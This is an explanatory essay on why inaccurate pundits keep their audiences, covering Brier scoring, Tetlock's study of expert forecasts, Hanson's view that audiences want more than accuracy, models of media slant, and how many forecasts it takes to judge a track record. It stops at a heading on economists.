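# Why inaccurate public forecasters keep their audiences, and what that means for claims about AI risk

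## Public forecasts and how they are scored

A public forecast is a claim about a future event made to a general audience, with or without a stated probability or date. Columnists, television commentators, bank economists, technology executives and academics make them about elections, wars, recessions, share prices and inventions. A pundit is someone people pay or follow for public commentary that includes forecasts.

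Many public forecasts turn out wrong, and the people who made them seldom lose their audience for it. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the presenters of the WNYC radio programme *On the Media* reviewed predictions by Bill Kristol, who edited the conservative magazine *The Weekly Standard*. In 2006 he had said that Barack Obama would not win a single primary against Hillary Clinton. Later he was "quite confident" that Joe Biden would enter the 2016 race, and he announced more than once that Donald Trump's support had peaked. Kristol admitted to being a poor forecaster and stayed on the air. The presenters also recalled Dick Morris, a former adviser to Bill Clinton who became a Republican commentator. In 2012 Morris forecast a landslide for Mitt Romney and said he based the forecast on polls, not on intuition.

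Writers on the subject offer several explanations for why inaccurate forecasters keep their audiences. Audiences may want something other than accuracy, or may be unable to tell who is accurate. Forecasters may be guarding their reputations, and editors may be picking the wrong people. Critics may also have overstated the charge, and public forecasters may be more accurate than their worst forecasts suggest. The same dispute now extends to public claims about artificial intelligence, where many of the forecast dates have not yet arrived.

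The predictions by Kristol and Morris are not enough to settle any of this. Anyone who makes hundreds of predictions will make some bad ones, and the presenters chose these because they were bad. Judging a forecaster fairly requires a track record, meaning all of the forecaster's scored predictions.

### Calibration and the Brier score

*Asking Better Questions* (2023), a paper on forecasting as an aid to leaders, divides the process into three steps. First, someone defines a question with clear resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for judging whether the forecast came true. Forecasters then submit numbers, and afterwards someone checks whose number came closest. Elections suit this procedure well because they have a date and officials declare the result.

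Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, because a single result is weak evidence of skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Clinton lost, so all of them favored the wrong candidate. But events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, so her loss alone cannot show that 70% was a bad estimate.

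Given many forecasts, one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. People can learn to be well calibrated. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) write that weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best calibrated of the professions researchers have studied, and attribute this to explicit predictions and quick, clear feedback.

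The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all the forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability for event i, oᵢ is its outcome and N is the number of events. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

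Suppose that seven of ten events happen, and compare three people who each give the same probability to all ten.

| Probability given to every event | Squared gap for each of the 7 that happened | Squared gap for each of the 3 that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person who said 90% was on the right side of 50% seven times out of ten, but scored no better than someone who answered 50% to everything. The three misses account for 2.43 of that person's total penalty of 2.50. When a forecaster gives the same probability p to every event, and a share f of the events happens, the average score is f(1 − f) + (p − f)². The first part is 0.21 for everyone in the table. The second part is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.04 for both 90% and 50% because both are 20 points away from 70%,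 the share of events that happened.

The formula also rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, she expects her best score from saying 70%. Under a rule that only counted right and wrong calls, she could claim certainty without lowering her expected score. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), a statistical paper that used data from a later forecasting tournament, notes that participants had a reason to report what they believed because they knew organisers would use Brier scores.

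Accuracy depends on calibration and also on the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which researchers call discrimination. Suppose a forecaster gives 100% to five of the same ten events, all of which happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. She is perfectly calibrated, as is the person who said 70% for all ten, but her discrimination gives her a better score, 0.12 instead of 0.21. A forecaster who always quotes the long-run average can be well calibrated but of very little use.

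### Tetlock's test of the experts

Most of what anyone knows about the accuracy of political experts as a group goes back to Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2017), first published in 2005. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) describe the study behind it in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. Tetlock recruited 284 volunteers whose professions included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, among them economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They took part anonymously. He asked them for probabilities on questions inside and outside their own fields, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts, the earliest from the mid-1980s.

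Other accounts give a count much lower than 82,000. Gardner and Tetlock, for example, write of some 28,000 predictions. The most likely reason is that the higher count includes every probability the experts gave, while the lower one counts each question once. *Expert Political judgment*, a summary on Jason Collins's blog, explains that the experts usually rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One question might ask whether a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. Three probabilities for each of about 27,500 questions would give roughly 82,000.

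Tetlock compared the experts with several rivals:

- chance, which gives each of the three outcomes an equal probability (Tetlock's name for this rival is a dart-throwing chimpanzee);
- mechanical rules that forecast more of the same, either no change or a continuation of the recent trend;
- formal statistical models;
- non-experts, some of them well informed and some not.

In Gardner and Tetlock's summary, the average expert did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than the rules that predict more of the same. Tschoegl and Armstrong give a harsher account, in which experts often did worse than someone who treats the three outcomes as equally likely, and barely beat informed non-experts, if at all. Both accounts put the experts close to chance. The statistical models beat everyone by a wide margin, according to another post on Collins's blog, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

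Someone who follows politics for a living can know more than a chimpanzee and still score worse, by being overconfident. Suppose an expert gives one of three outcomes an 80% chance and the others 10% each. The average squared gap between these probabilities and the result (1 for the outcome that happens, 0 for the others) is 0.02 if the favoured outcome happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The chimpanzee, which gives each outcome a third, always gets 0.22. The expert's favourites have to happen about 57% of the time to match the chimpanzee's score. An expert whose favourites happen half the time does much better than the third expected from luck, but still scores worse than the chimpanzee.

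Tetlock found similar overconfidence among the experts. He told Shrink Rap Radio that when they said they were 90% sure, the event happened about 70% of the time, and when they said 70%, it happened about half the time. The first result matches the 90% forecaster in the table above, who did no better than someone answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. By the same formula, the second result gives a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse.

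Gardner and Tetlock argue that once forecasters know about as much as an attentive reader of a good newspaper or magazine, further expertise, including a doctorate or professorship, adds little to their accuracy. Armstrong reached a similar view in 1980 from about a dozen small studies.

These results do not prove that experts know nothing. Tetlock tested individuals who worked alone, which he and Gardner say is hardly the ideal way to forecast. The economist Bryan Caplan, at Econlib (2007), objects that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock left out what he called dumb questions, on which experts might have done well. So the study measures only how well experts do on questions with real doubt about the answer, although these are also the questions that audiences bring to pundits.

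### Hedgehogs and foxes

The averages hide a difference between two groups of experts. Tetlock called them hedgehogs and foxes, after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus that Isaiah Berlin had made famous: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to many subjects, while foxes combine many small ideas, some of which may conflict, and are more ready to change their minds.

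Tetlock sorted the experts by asking them how they reasoned and by looking at how they explained their forecasts. Hedgehogs wanted simple, elegant analysis and were far more likely than foxes to call something certain or impossible. Their explanations built towards one conclusion, using "moreover" more often than "however". Foxes drew on several kinds of analysis and often qualified their points with "but" and "although". Most people have something of both, so the labels mark the ends of a scale.

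Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, in both calibration and discrimination. Gardner and Tetlock write that random guessing, Tetlock's chimpanzee benchmark, beat the hedgehogs "rather soundly". Foxes beat the chimpanzee and sometimes the more-of-the-same rules, though not by a wide margin. Tschoegl and Armstrong say that neither group beat the simple rules, but their account also has foxes doing better than chance and hedgehogs worse.

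Little else about the experts affected their accuracy. Conservatives and liberals did equally well, as did optimists and pessimists, according to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007). Qualifications and access to classified information did not separate good forecasters from bad ones. Hedgehogs did not all err in the same direction. Their average forecast was close to the foxes' average, but individual hedgehogs strayed further from it.

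Tetlock could, however, push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving rival outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%, which breaks a basic rule of probability. People tend to think a scenario more likely when they imagine it in detail, and someone who is open to every scenario may raise the probability of each one without lowering the rest. Hedgehogs' defenders credit them with correct bold predictions that more cautious forecasters miss.

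### Whether better-known experts do worse

Tetlock's most relevant finding is that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues (quoted in *Everybody's an Expert*, Louis Menand's *New Yorker* review of the book). In the Wharton interview he went further, saying that the confident pundits the media seek out are on average not nearly as good at forecasting as the dull ones.

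The link is real but modest, which makes it a weak guide to any particular columnist. Page 63 of the book, reproduced in Pablo Stafforini's collection of quotations as *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, reports that experts who argued in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other" tended to be less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less in the limelight (r = 0.28). A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in prominence between experts. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more balanced thinker of two experts drawn at random would be the less prominent one about 59 times in 100.

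Both numbers are correlations with the habit of balanced argument, so neither directly measures the relationship between fame and accuracy. If that habit were the only connection between prominence and overconfidence, the correlation between the two would be about 0.10 (0.37 × 0.28). It could be higher if prominent people are overconfident for other reasons too. Overconfidence is also only one part of inaccuracy, since a famous expert may overstate every probability and still be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

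The correlation also doesn't establish what causes what. Tetlock thought that causation ran both ways, since confident experts make better quotations and may also seek attention. The first would indicate a fault in how the media choose experts, and the second in which experts volunteer. The sample included only experts who agreed to let a psychologist score them under a promise of anonymity, and the most famous pundits may have been less willing to take part. Television stars could be worse forecasters than the study implies, but the study cannot show it.

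### Explaining misses, and avoiding them

Tetlock also asked the experts what they made of their failures. Few concluded that their view of the world needed repair, and several defences came up again and again:

- The forecast was nearly right. The predicted event "almost came to pass", and would have but for some accident. Churchill said much the same of the Gallipoli campaign in the First World War, which he had sponsored and which failed.
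- Only the timing was off. The event has not happened yet, but it will.
- An outside shock intervened. The reasoning was sound until something happened that nobody could have foreseen.
- The conditions never held. The forecast assumed a certain policy, and the government adopted a different one.

Dick Morris gave another reason for his forecast a week after the 2012 election. He told the Fox News presenter Sean Hannity that the Romney campaign had been falling apart, that people were not optimistic, and that he had felt a duty to say what he did. A forecast made for that reason is closer to encouragement than to prediction. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that pundits hope to make an outcome more likely by predicting it.

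Any of these defences can be true, since some recessions do arrive a year late. They are suspect because experts apply them mostly to their misses. If a near miss counts in a forecaster's favour, then a prediction that only just came true ought to count against her, but people rarely volunteer that. Tetlock's 1998 article on the subject is subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right".

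A probability should already allow for surprises. A forecaster who knows that they happen can say 70% instead of 95%, and one who is sure of an event but unsure of its date can give a lower figure for this year than for this decade. Good and bad luck should roughly even out over a long record, but they may not over a short one, because a single surprise can upset dozens of forecasts at once. The collapse of the Soviet Union would have upset many predictions about Europe, whatever their quality. This is one reason it matters that Tetlock's study ran for nearly two decades.

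The defences matter only when a forecast was clear enough to fail, and much punditry is too vague for that. A Brier score requires a probability and an outcome, and vague wording can remove either. In the sentence "Saudi Arabia could face serious instability", the word "could" might mean 20% or 70%. If the instability comes, the first reading scores 0.64 and the second 0.09. If it does not, they score 0.04 and 0.49. The speaker and the speaker's admirers can choose the more flattering reading afterwards. "Serious instability" also has no agreed threshold, so two honest judges could disagree about whether it occurred. The sentence gives no date either, so the forecast can never fail, because the instability could still come later.

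Forecasters call one check on this the "clairvoyance test". A claim passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could say whether it came true without asking the forecaster what it meant. "The king of Saudi Arabia will lose the throne before 1 January 2030" passes. Kristol's remark that Trump had hit a ceiling of about 30% very nearly passes too, since polls could refute it. That is partly why it was easier to hold against him than a vaguer remark would have been.

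Conditional forecasts are harder to score, even when the forecaster means them seriously. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock give the example of an adviser who says policy X will lead to result Y. A judge must first decide whether the government adopted X as the adviser intended. Governments usually adopt something close to X, so if the result is not very close to Y, the adviser can say that nobody tried the real policy, and there may be no way to prove otherwise. Pundits who mainly make such forecasts build up no track record, good or bad, which suits many of them. Tetlock describes their position as "close-to-zero accountability" in a passage that *book review expert political judgment* (2019) reprints.

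## The view that audiences want something other than accuracy

Pundits can avoid building a track record because few people ask them for one. One explanation is that people follow commentators for amusement, company and arguments they can use, and a commentator can provide all of these while getting every election wrong. A more accurate forecast would rarely help an ordinary viewer. She has one vote, and she would do little differently if she learned that a candidate's chance of winning was 60% rather than 80%.

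### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in 2011, in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*. He was replying to Gardner and Tetlock, who found it strange that companies and governments spend so much on forecasts and so little on checking them. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Cheap tools for measuring and improving accuracy already exist. His main example is the prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as a probability.
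2. Organisations that know about these tools mostly turn them down. Hanson had tried to sell firms internal markets in which employees would forecast sales or completion dates. The firms usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate, and still didn't want them.
3. So either accuracy costs more than it appears to, or the buyers value it less than they say.
4. The likelier answer is that they value it less, because forecasting is a minor part of what pundits, academics and managers do for other people.

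Hanson says little about hidden costs, beyond suggesting that people find it harder to think about the past and future than they admit. He spends more of the essay on what forecasters offer besides accuracy. Pundits entertain and educate. They also give people a shared topic, since readers of the same few columnists can show that they are well read by discussing them. Readers also gain something by associating themselves with an impressive pundit who has credentials and a clear philosophy. Hedgehogs are good for this because they are easy to understand and classify. Academics offer their students and patrons a similar association with prestige, and earn more credit for mastering difficult methods than for being right.

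Managers use forecasts to keep a project's supporters united, and a later, gloomier forecast could divide them. If the project fails, a record of respected colleagues' doubts could be used to blame the managers. Managers also want their staff to believe that a deadline is achievable but not certain to be met, and an accurate probability could undermine that belief. A story in Gardner and Tetlock's own essay on Cato Unbound fits this view. During the Second World War, the young statistician Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but "needs them for planning purposes".

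Hanson's evidence about pundits' audiences is thin. A "well-connected reporter" told him that a major Washington-area media firm had abandoned a large project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. He names neither the reporter nor the firm, and the firm may have blamed its readers when it had other reasons for dropping an expensive project.

Television weather provides a better test, because viewers can check the forecast every day. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses a seven-month study of stations in Kansas City. Every station manager and meteorologist said accuracy mattered, but none kept records of their forecasts or compared them with the weather over the long term. One manager said presentation mattered more than accuracy in hiring. Hanson asks why anyone would expect audiences to demand more accuracy from reporting on a foreign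 crisis, which they cannot check for themselves.

One good reply, from a comment on Overcoming Bias, is that most local forecasters condense the same government forecasts, so they barely differ in accuracy. Even a viewer who cares a great deal about accuracy then loses almost nothing by choosing the most charming presenter. Pundits do differ in accuracy, as Tetlock showed by comparing foxes and hedgehogs, so the habits of weather viewers may be a poor guide to how people would choose between pundits.

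### Punditry as entertainment

The journalist Ezra Klein made a blunter version of the argument in The American Prospect in December 2008. He wrote that people who like politics want television programmes about politics, just as people who like sport want programmes about sport, and that pundits are there to make those programmes entertaining so that the network can sell advertising. Ratings therefore decide whether a programme is cancelled or becomes the flagship, he argued, however accurate or inaccurate it is.

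Steve Benen agreed with Klein's description but not with the comfort Klein seemed to take in it. In Washington Monthly's *The Point of Pundits* (2008), he argued that pundits, like good newspaper columnists, ought to add context and perspective that the audience lacks. He also used the sporting comparison against Klein, saying he would hope that viewers would stop taking a sports commentator seriously if his predictions were always wrong and his rumours never proved true. Benen gives no evidence that they would, but his example exposes a gap in Klein's argument, because a programme's ratings don't show whether viewers would ignore its errors if someone counted them.

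Competition may push even conscientious pundits towards entertainment. The linguist Mark Liberman, quoted in Crooked Timber's *The Pundit's Dilemma* (2009), compared their position to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does best by behaving selfishly, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He argued that an interesting story always benefits its promoter more than an accurate one, which leaves the public worse informed. He thought scientists faced a similar temptation to oversell their findings.

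Emotive content may not always win an audience's commitment. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), a field study of a news platform, found that such content led people to open more articles, but not to spend longer on each one, visit on more days or subscribe. These articles may satisfy readers' curiosity without attaching them to the platform. A publisher funded by advertising can still profit from the extra views, but one funded by subscriptions has to offer something more, though not necessarily accuracy.

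### News that agrees with its readers

People may also want to hear that they are right. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) presents an economic model in which readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs, and newspapers can slant a story by choosing which facts to leave out. Suppose that unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. Two papers can slant this story in opposite directions without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and reports 200,000 more people out of work. The other announces a "Turnaround in Sight" and says that unemployment inched up by just 0.2 points.

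In the model, a reader's satisfaction is

U = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

where u is the basic value of reading the paper and P is its price. The reader believes b, the data indicate d, and the paper reports n. The slant s is the gap between n and d. The weights χ and φ measure how much the reader dislikes slant and how much she dislikes disagreement. The report that suits her best is a weighted average of her belief and the data:

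n = (φb + χd) / (φ + χ)

If a reader believes the economy will grow by 1%, the data indicate 3%, and she dislikes slant and disagreement with her beliefs equally, her ideal newspaper reports 2%. If she dislikes disagreement three times as much as slant, it reports 1.5%. If she doesn't mind disagreement (φ is zero), she wants only information, and newspapers don't slant.

Competition does not cure the slant. As long as readers value news enough to keep buying, the model gives these results:

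| | One newspaper | Two competing newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers share a belief | It slants towards that belief | Both slant towards it just as much, at a lower price |
| Readers' beliefs vary | It slants towards the middle of the range | They slant in opposite directions, each further than its most extreme readers would like |

Surprisingly, the two papers slant their reports more than even their most extreme readers want. Suppose that readers' beliefs run evenly from −1 to +1, the data indicate 0, and readers dislike slant and disagreement equally. The reader at +1 would most like a report of 0.5, but the paper on her side reports 0.75. The papers move this far apart because it makes switching between them harder for readers in the middle, which lets both charge more. However, opposed papers leave out different facts, so a conscientious reader who buys both can recover the whole story.

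Mullainathan and Shleifer wrote about news, but their model has implications for forecasts too. Readers can sometimes tell that a report is slanted by comparing it with other facts. Nobody can check a forecast against the outcome until later, and few people go back to do so, so slant may hurt a pundit even less. In the formula, as χ falls towards zero, n approaches b, and the pundit tells the audience what it already believes. Pundits should therefore all err in the same direction when their audience agrees on something, and in opposite directions when the public is divided, in which case their average might be quite accurate.

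Tetlock's hedgehogs fit the divided case, since their more extreme forecasts roughly cancelled out. However, they forecast anonymously, so they had no audience to please. If audiences' demand for agreement contributes to extreme forecasts, it may do so by selecting pundits who sincerely hold extreme views, without any of them changing a forecast to suit the public.

### Hanson's remedy

Hanson sees some hope in the fact that people claim to care about accuracy more than they do, because this hypocrisy means they can be embarrassed. He compares forecasting to punctuality. Punctual and unpunctual cultures both have clocks, but only people in the punctual ones remember who was late and think less of them. He argues that a method of recording forecasts will likewise achieve little until people respect good records and look down on bad ones.

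Hanson's preferred tool is the bet. Two people who bet must define their disagreement clearly enough to settle it, and the payment leaves a record of who was right. Hanson wanted governments to legalize such bets, and then for it to become shameful to disagree in public and refuse either to clarify the disagreement or to bet a respectable sum on it.

Hanson tried a mild form of this on two fellow contributors, the economist John Cochrane and the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs*, he called it "a bit suspicious" that neither had offered to help design a scored contest between hedgehogs and foxes. Bueno de Mesquita answered that he had entered a government forecasting competition in 2003, had "won" it, and would gladly enter another. Hanson praised him but objected that the contest had compared about six quantitative methods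 and had probably included no foxes. So a challenge can prompt a forecaster to disclose his record, at least if he thinks it is good.

### Other reasons for leaving the tools unused

Hanson's argument depends on ruling out other reasons for declining cheap tools, and there are several. One obvious reason in 2011 was the law. Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish nevertheless blamed weak demand in an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why prediction markets are not popular* (2024). They argued that prediction markets appeal neither to savers, who want their wealth to grow, nor to gamblers, who want thrills.

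Hanania's *Prediction Markets Need Prestige* notes that trading on prediction markets exploded from mid-2025, when they became legal in practice. The law had therefore been holding back demand, but mostly demand for betting. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), by the forecaster Dan Schwarz, about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, one of the two largest markets, goes on sport. On its rival Polymarket, sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80%. Schwarz finds that people outside the markets, such as energy traders and shipping companies, clearly want forecasts of conflict and similar risks, but he sees little sign that anyone acts on most other forecasts. Hanania adds that intellectuals and pundits do not use the markets to prove themselves. This supports Hanson's view that legal betting would not be enough unless what people respect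 also changed.

The law cannot explain why people also ignore forecasts that are free and legal. Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts without any betting, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years. Schwarz, its former chief technology officer, says they have had "minimal institutional impact". He writes that people want accurate probabilities, but also narratives, histories and answers to follow-up questions. Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus gave a different reason in Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?*. He said decision-makers want to know what will happen, and when an analyst tells them 70%, they can't tell whether that number is right. Such people might value accuracy highly and still have no use for a forecast they cannot judge.

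The cost of running an internal prediction market also matters, even when the software is cheap. Michael Story, who comes from the forecasting community, usually advises leaders against these markets, including leaders who are keen to try them. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations*, he explains that they often improve a firm's accuracy on questions it cares less about. A market needs a question with a clear answer, and "Will the product launch by June?" is easier to settle than "Are we building the right product?"

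The people who decline to use the tools may also be protecting their own interests. Gardner and Tetlock replied to Hanson that scoring threatens anyone whose status depends on seeming to have foresight. A famous columnist would lose standing with a bad score, and even a fairly good one would fall short of what fans imagined. By 2026 Hanson was also stressing this kind of obstacle. In the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he was asked why firms and governments still rarely use the markets, and he said that innovation is hard, especially when it threatens the people in charge. If that is right, a firm's owners could want accuracy while its managers block it, and the firm's refusal would be evidence only of what the managers want.

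In their reply, Gardner and Tetlock also assume that fans read a columnist partly because they expect accurate forecasts. If fans didn't care about accuracy, a bad score wouldn't hurt the columnist. Hanson could answer that a bad score embarrasses fans who only pretend to care. Famous pundits would avoid being scored under either account, so their reluctance isn't evidence for one over the other.

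### What a loyal audience reveals

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, but this works only if people can see what they are choosing. A viewer who picks an inaccurate pundit over an accurate one, with no record of either, may still care about accuracy. She may not notice what her choice is based on. In a class published by Edge, Tetlock warned that people easily replace the question of whether a forecast is accurate with whether it is an interesting story.

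A preference for agreement is just as hard to identify. In a rival model by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro, readers want only accuracy, but they think better of a source whose reports match what they already expect. Suppose a viewer thinks a recession is 80% likely. Half of all pundits are good, meaning they are right about recessions 90% of the time, and the other half are right only 60% of the time. She should put the chance that a pundit is good at 57% if he predicts a recession and 37% if he doesn't. She will therefore choose the pundit who agrees with her, as she would if she wanted agreement for its own sake. But the models differ on the remedy. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's, slant shrinks when people get independent evidence of the truth, and competition between outlets can reduce it.

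*The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) separated the two motives in experiments with over 7,000 US voters. The first experiment used a Congressional Budget Office report, which estimated that a minimum wage bill would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Boston Herald* had published one article that gave both figures and another that gave only the job losses. The researchers told each person about one of the two articles, then offered a free newsletter of the *Herald*'s economic coverage. A second experiment did the same with a Republican healthcare plan and an article slanted to the left.

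| | Sign-ups after a balanced article | Change after a right-slanted article | Change after a left-slanted article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | about 18% | −8.6 points | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Trump voters | about 19% | +0.5 points (not significant) | −5.2 points |

Both groups rated the slanted coverage as less accurate, even when it favoured their own side. If they had wanted only accuracy, they would have avoided slant in either direction. But slant in their favour did not significantly raise sign-ups in either group, as it should have if they had wanted only agreement. Chopra and his colleagues estimate that the two motives matter about equally.

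This result is good evidence against both the strongest form of the claim that audiences don't care about accuracy and the idea that they care only about accuracy. But the study concerned a newsletter about economic policy, and the researchers told people exactly what the newspaper had left out, which is help that pundits' audiences seldom get.

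## The view that audiences cannot tell who is accurate

A viewer might want accurate forecasts and still follow a bad forecaster because she has no practical way to find a better one. She soon learns whether a plumber has fixed a leak, but she would have to compile a pundit's track record herself to learn whether he is any good.

Much of what pundits say has no stated probability and no date, so a listener could not score it. If she kept only the claims with a clear answer, she might have very few for each person. *Evidence-based investing research*, from the investment-research site CXO Advisory, looked at 60 stock market experts who had each made at least three annual forecasts between 2003 and 2007. The man with the smallest average error, 1.5%, had made exactly three. With 60 people and so few forecasts each, someone is likely to come close every time by luck.

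Other forecasts take years to resolve. If a pundit predicts what the world will be like in ten years, viewers cannot check the prediction for a decade. By then, the pundit may have retired and the viewers may have forgotten it.

Wrong forecasts also tend to go unrecorded. Forecasters have little reason to advertise them, and journalists often don't check for them. *The Wall Street Journal* ranks economic forecasters every year, but Big Think complained that the ranking for 2012 was based on four numbers, and that the newspaper wrote about the winners without mentioning how accurate they had been before. A different forecaster came first almost every year.

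Hand-picked successes may mislead people even when they know the examples were selected. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout than those who had seen the graduates, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased. Readers of a pundit's list of correct predictions may make the same mistake.

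Hanson could reply that track records are missing because few people want them. An audience that cared enough could insist on dates and probabilities, and pay someone to record the forecasts that failed. But it would still have to wait for the outcomes of a surprisingly large number of forecasts.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose that a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time in the long run, while someone flipping a coin is right 50% of the time. To tell them apart, a statistician first decides how often to tolerate two kinds of mistake:

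- A 5% two-sided test mistakes a coin flipper for someone with a real difference from chance 5% of the time. "Two-sided" means that the test looks for unusually bad records as well as unusually good ones.
- A test with 80% power detects the 60% forecaster four times in five, and misses her otherwise.

The number of questions needed is then

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

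The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much the coin flipper's and the forecaster's results vary by luck. The bottom of the fraction is the gap in accuracy, which the formula squares, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

| Long-run accuracy | Calls needed to tell it from a coin flip |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
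| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

A pundit who makes one clear call a month would take just over 16 years to reach 194 calls. The calls must also be independent, meaning that the result of one gives no clue to the result of another. The statistician Nate Silver called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 US presidential election, but this amounted to far fewer than 50 tests of skill, because most of the states were never in doubt and polling errors often run in the same direction in many states at once.

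Short records are easy to misread. Over 20 calls, a coin flipper gets at least 12 right about a quarter of the time, and a forecaster whose long-run accuracy is 60% gets 10 or fewer right almost as often. Comparing two pundits is harder still, because luck affects both records. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and they answer different questions, meeting the same standard of proof takes about 388 calls from each.

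A viewer choosing between those two pundits doesn't need that standard of proof, because even a short record helps her choose. If each makes 20 calls, the more accurate pundit will have the better record about 68% of the time and the worse record about 21% of the time, and they will tie otherwise. The sampling problem explains why a viewer would often choose wrongly, but it gives her no reason to ignore a record if she has one.

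Track records are also more useful in some fields than in others. Stock analysts forecast the same companies' earnings repeatedly, in numbers anyone can check. *Lured by the Consensus* (2014) ranks analysts by past accuracy and finds that highly ranked analysts' forecasts contain more information than those of analysts as a whole. Political pundits rarely have such clear records. Even Tetlock's experts answered only about 97 questions each on average. He could compare foxes with hedgehogs because he pooled many people's answers, but a reader trying to judge one columnist can't do that.

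### How a correct bold call can be a bad sign

When a forecaster has no long record, people tend to judge them by a memorable success. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that this can mislead, because correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a crash or a runaway hit, may be a sign of poor judgment.

Their argument starts from a model in which forecasters receive noisy signals, such as sales figures, surveys or hunches, that reflect partly the truth and partly chance. If a signal points to a boom, sensible forecasters recognize that part of the reason is probably luck, so they forecast something closer to average. Other forecasters overreact and take the signal at face value. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information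 seldom predict them. The people who overreact therefore make most of the extreme predictions, and so most of the extreme predictions that prove correct.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Let the outcome y follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Two forecasters each see a signal s = y + e, where the noise e also has a variance of 1. The first forecasts s/2, which is the best forecast because half of the variation in the signal is noise. The overreactor forecasts s. Call an outcome or forecast extreme if it is above 2. About 2.3% of outcomes are extreme. The table adds a third forecaster, who discounts the signal correctly and has only a tenth of the noise.

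| Forecaster | Share of extreme events called | Share of extreme forecasts that come true | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, noisy signal | 6% | 61% | 0.50 |
| Overreacting, same noisy signal | 64% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Careful, much better signal | 62% | 79% | 0.09 |

The overreactor calls ten times as many extreme events as the careful forecaster with the same information. If the two types are equally common, about 91% of the people who called any given boom will be overreactors. Yet the overreactor's average error is twice the careful forecaster's, and no smaller than the error of someone who ignores the signal and always forecasts 0.

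The third forecaster shows when the result fails. She predicts about as many extreme events as the overreactor does, but she is by far the most accurate of the three. A correct extreme forecast is a good sign if enough forecasters have better information, as she does, but if few do, most correct extreme forecasts will still come from overreactors. Viewers who see only the successes can't tell the two kinds of forecaster apart, but they could if they also saw the extreme forecasts that failed.

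There is independent evidence that people overreact in the way the model requires. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports experiments in which people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. The model is therefore most plausible where good information is scarce. Audiences might likewise read too much into one correct call, which is weak evidence of skill, and too little into a long record, which is strong evidence. However, professional forecasters do not divide neatly into the model's two types. Broer and Kohlhas find in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that these forecasters revise their economic forecasts too much overall, but overreact to some public information and underreact to other information.

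### Testing the idea on economists

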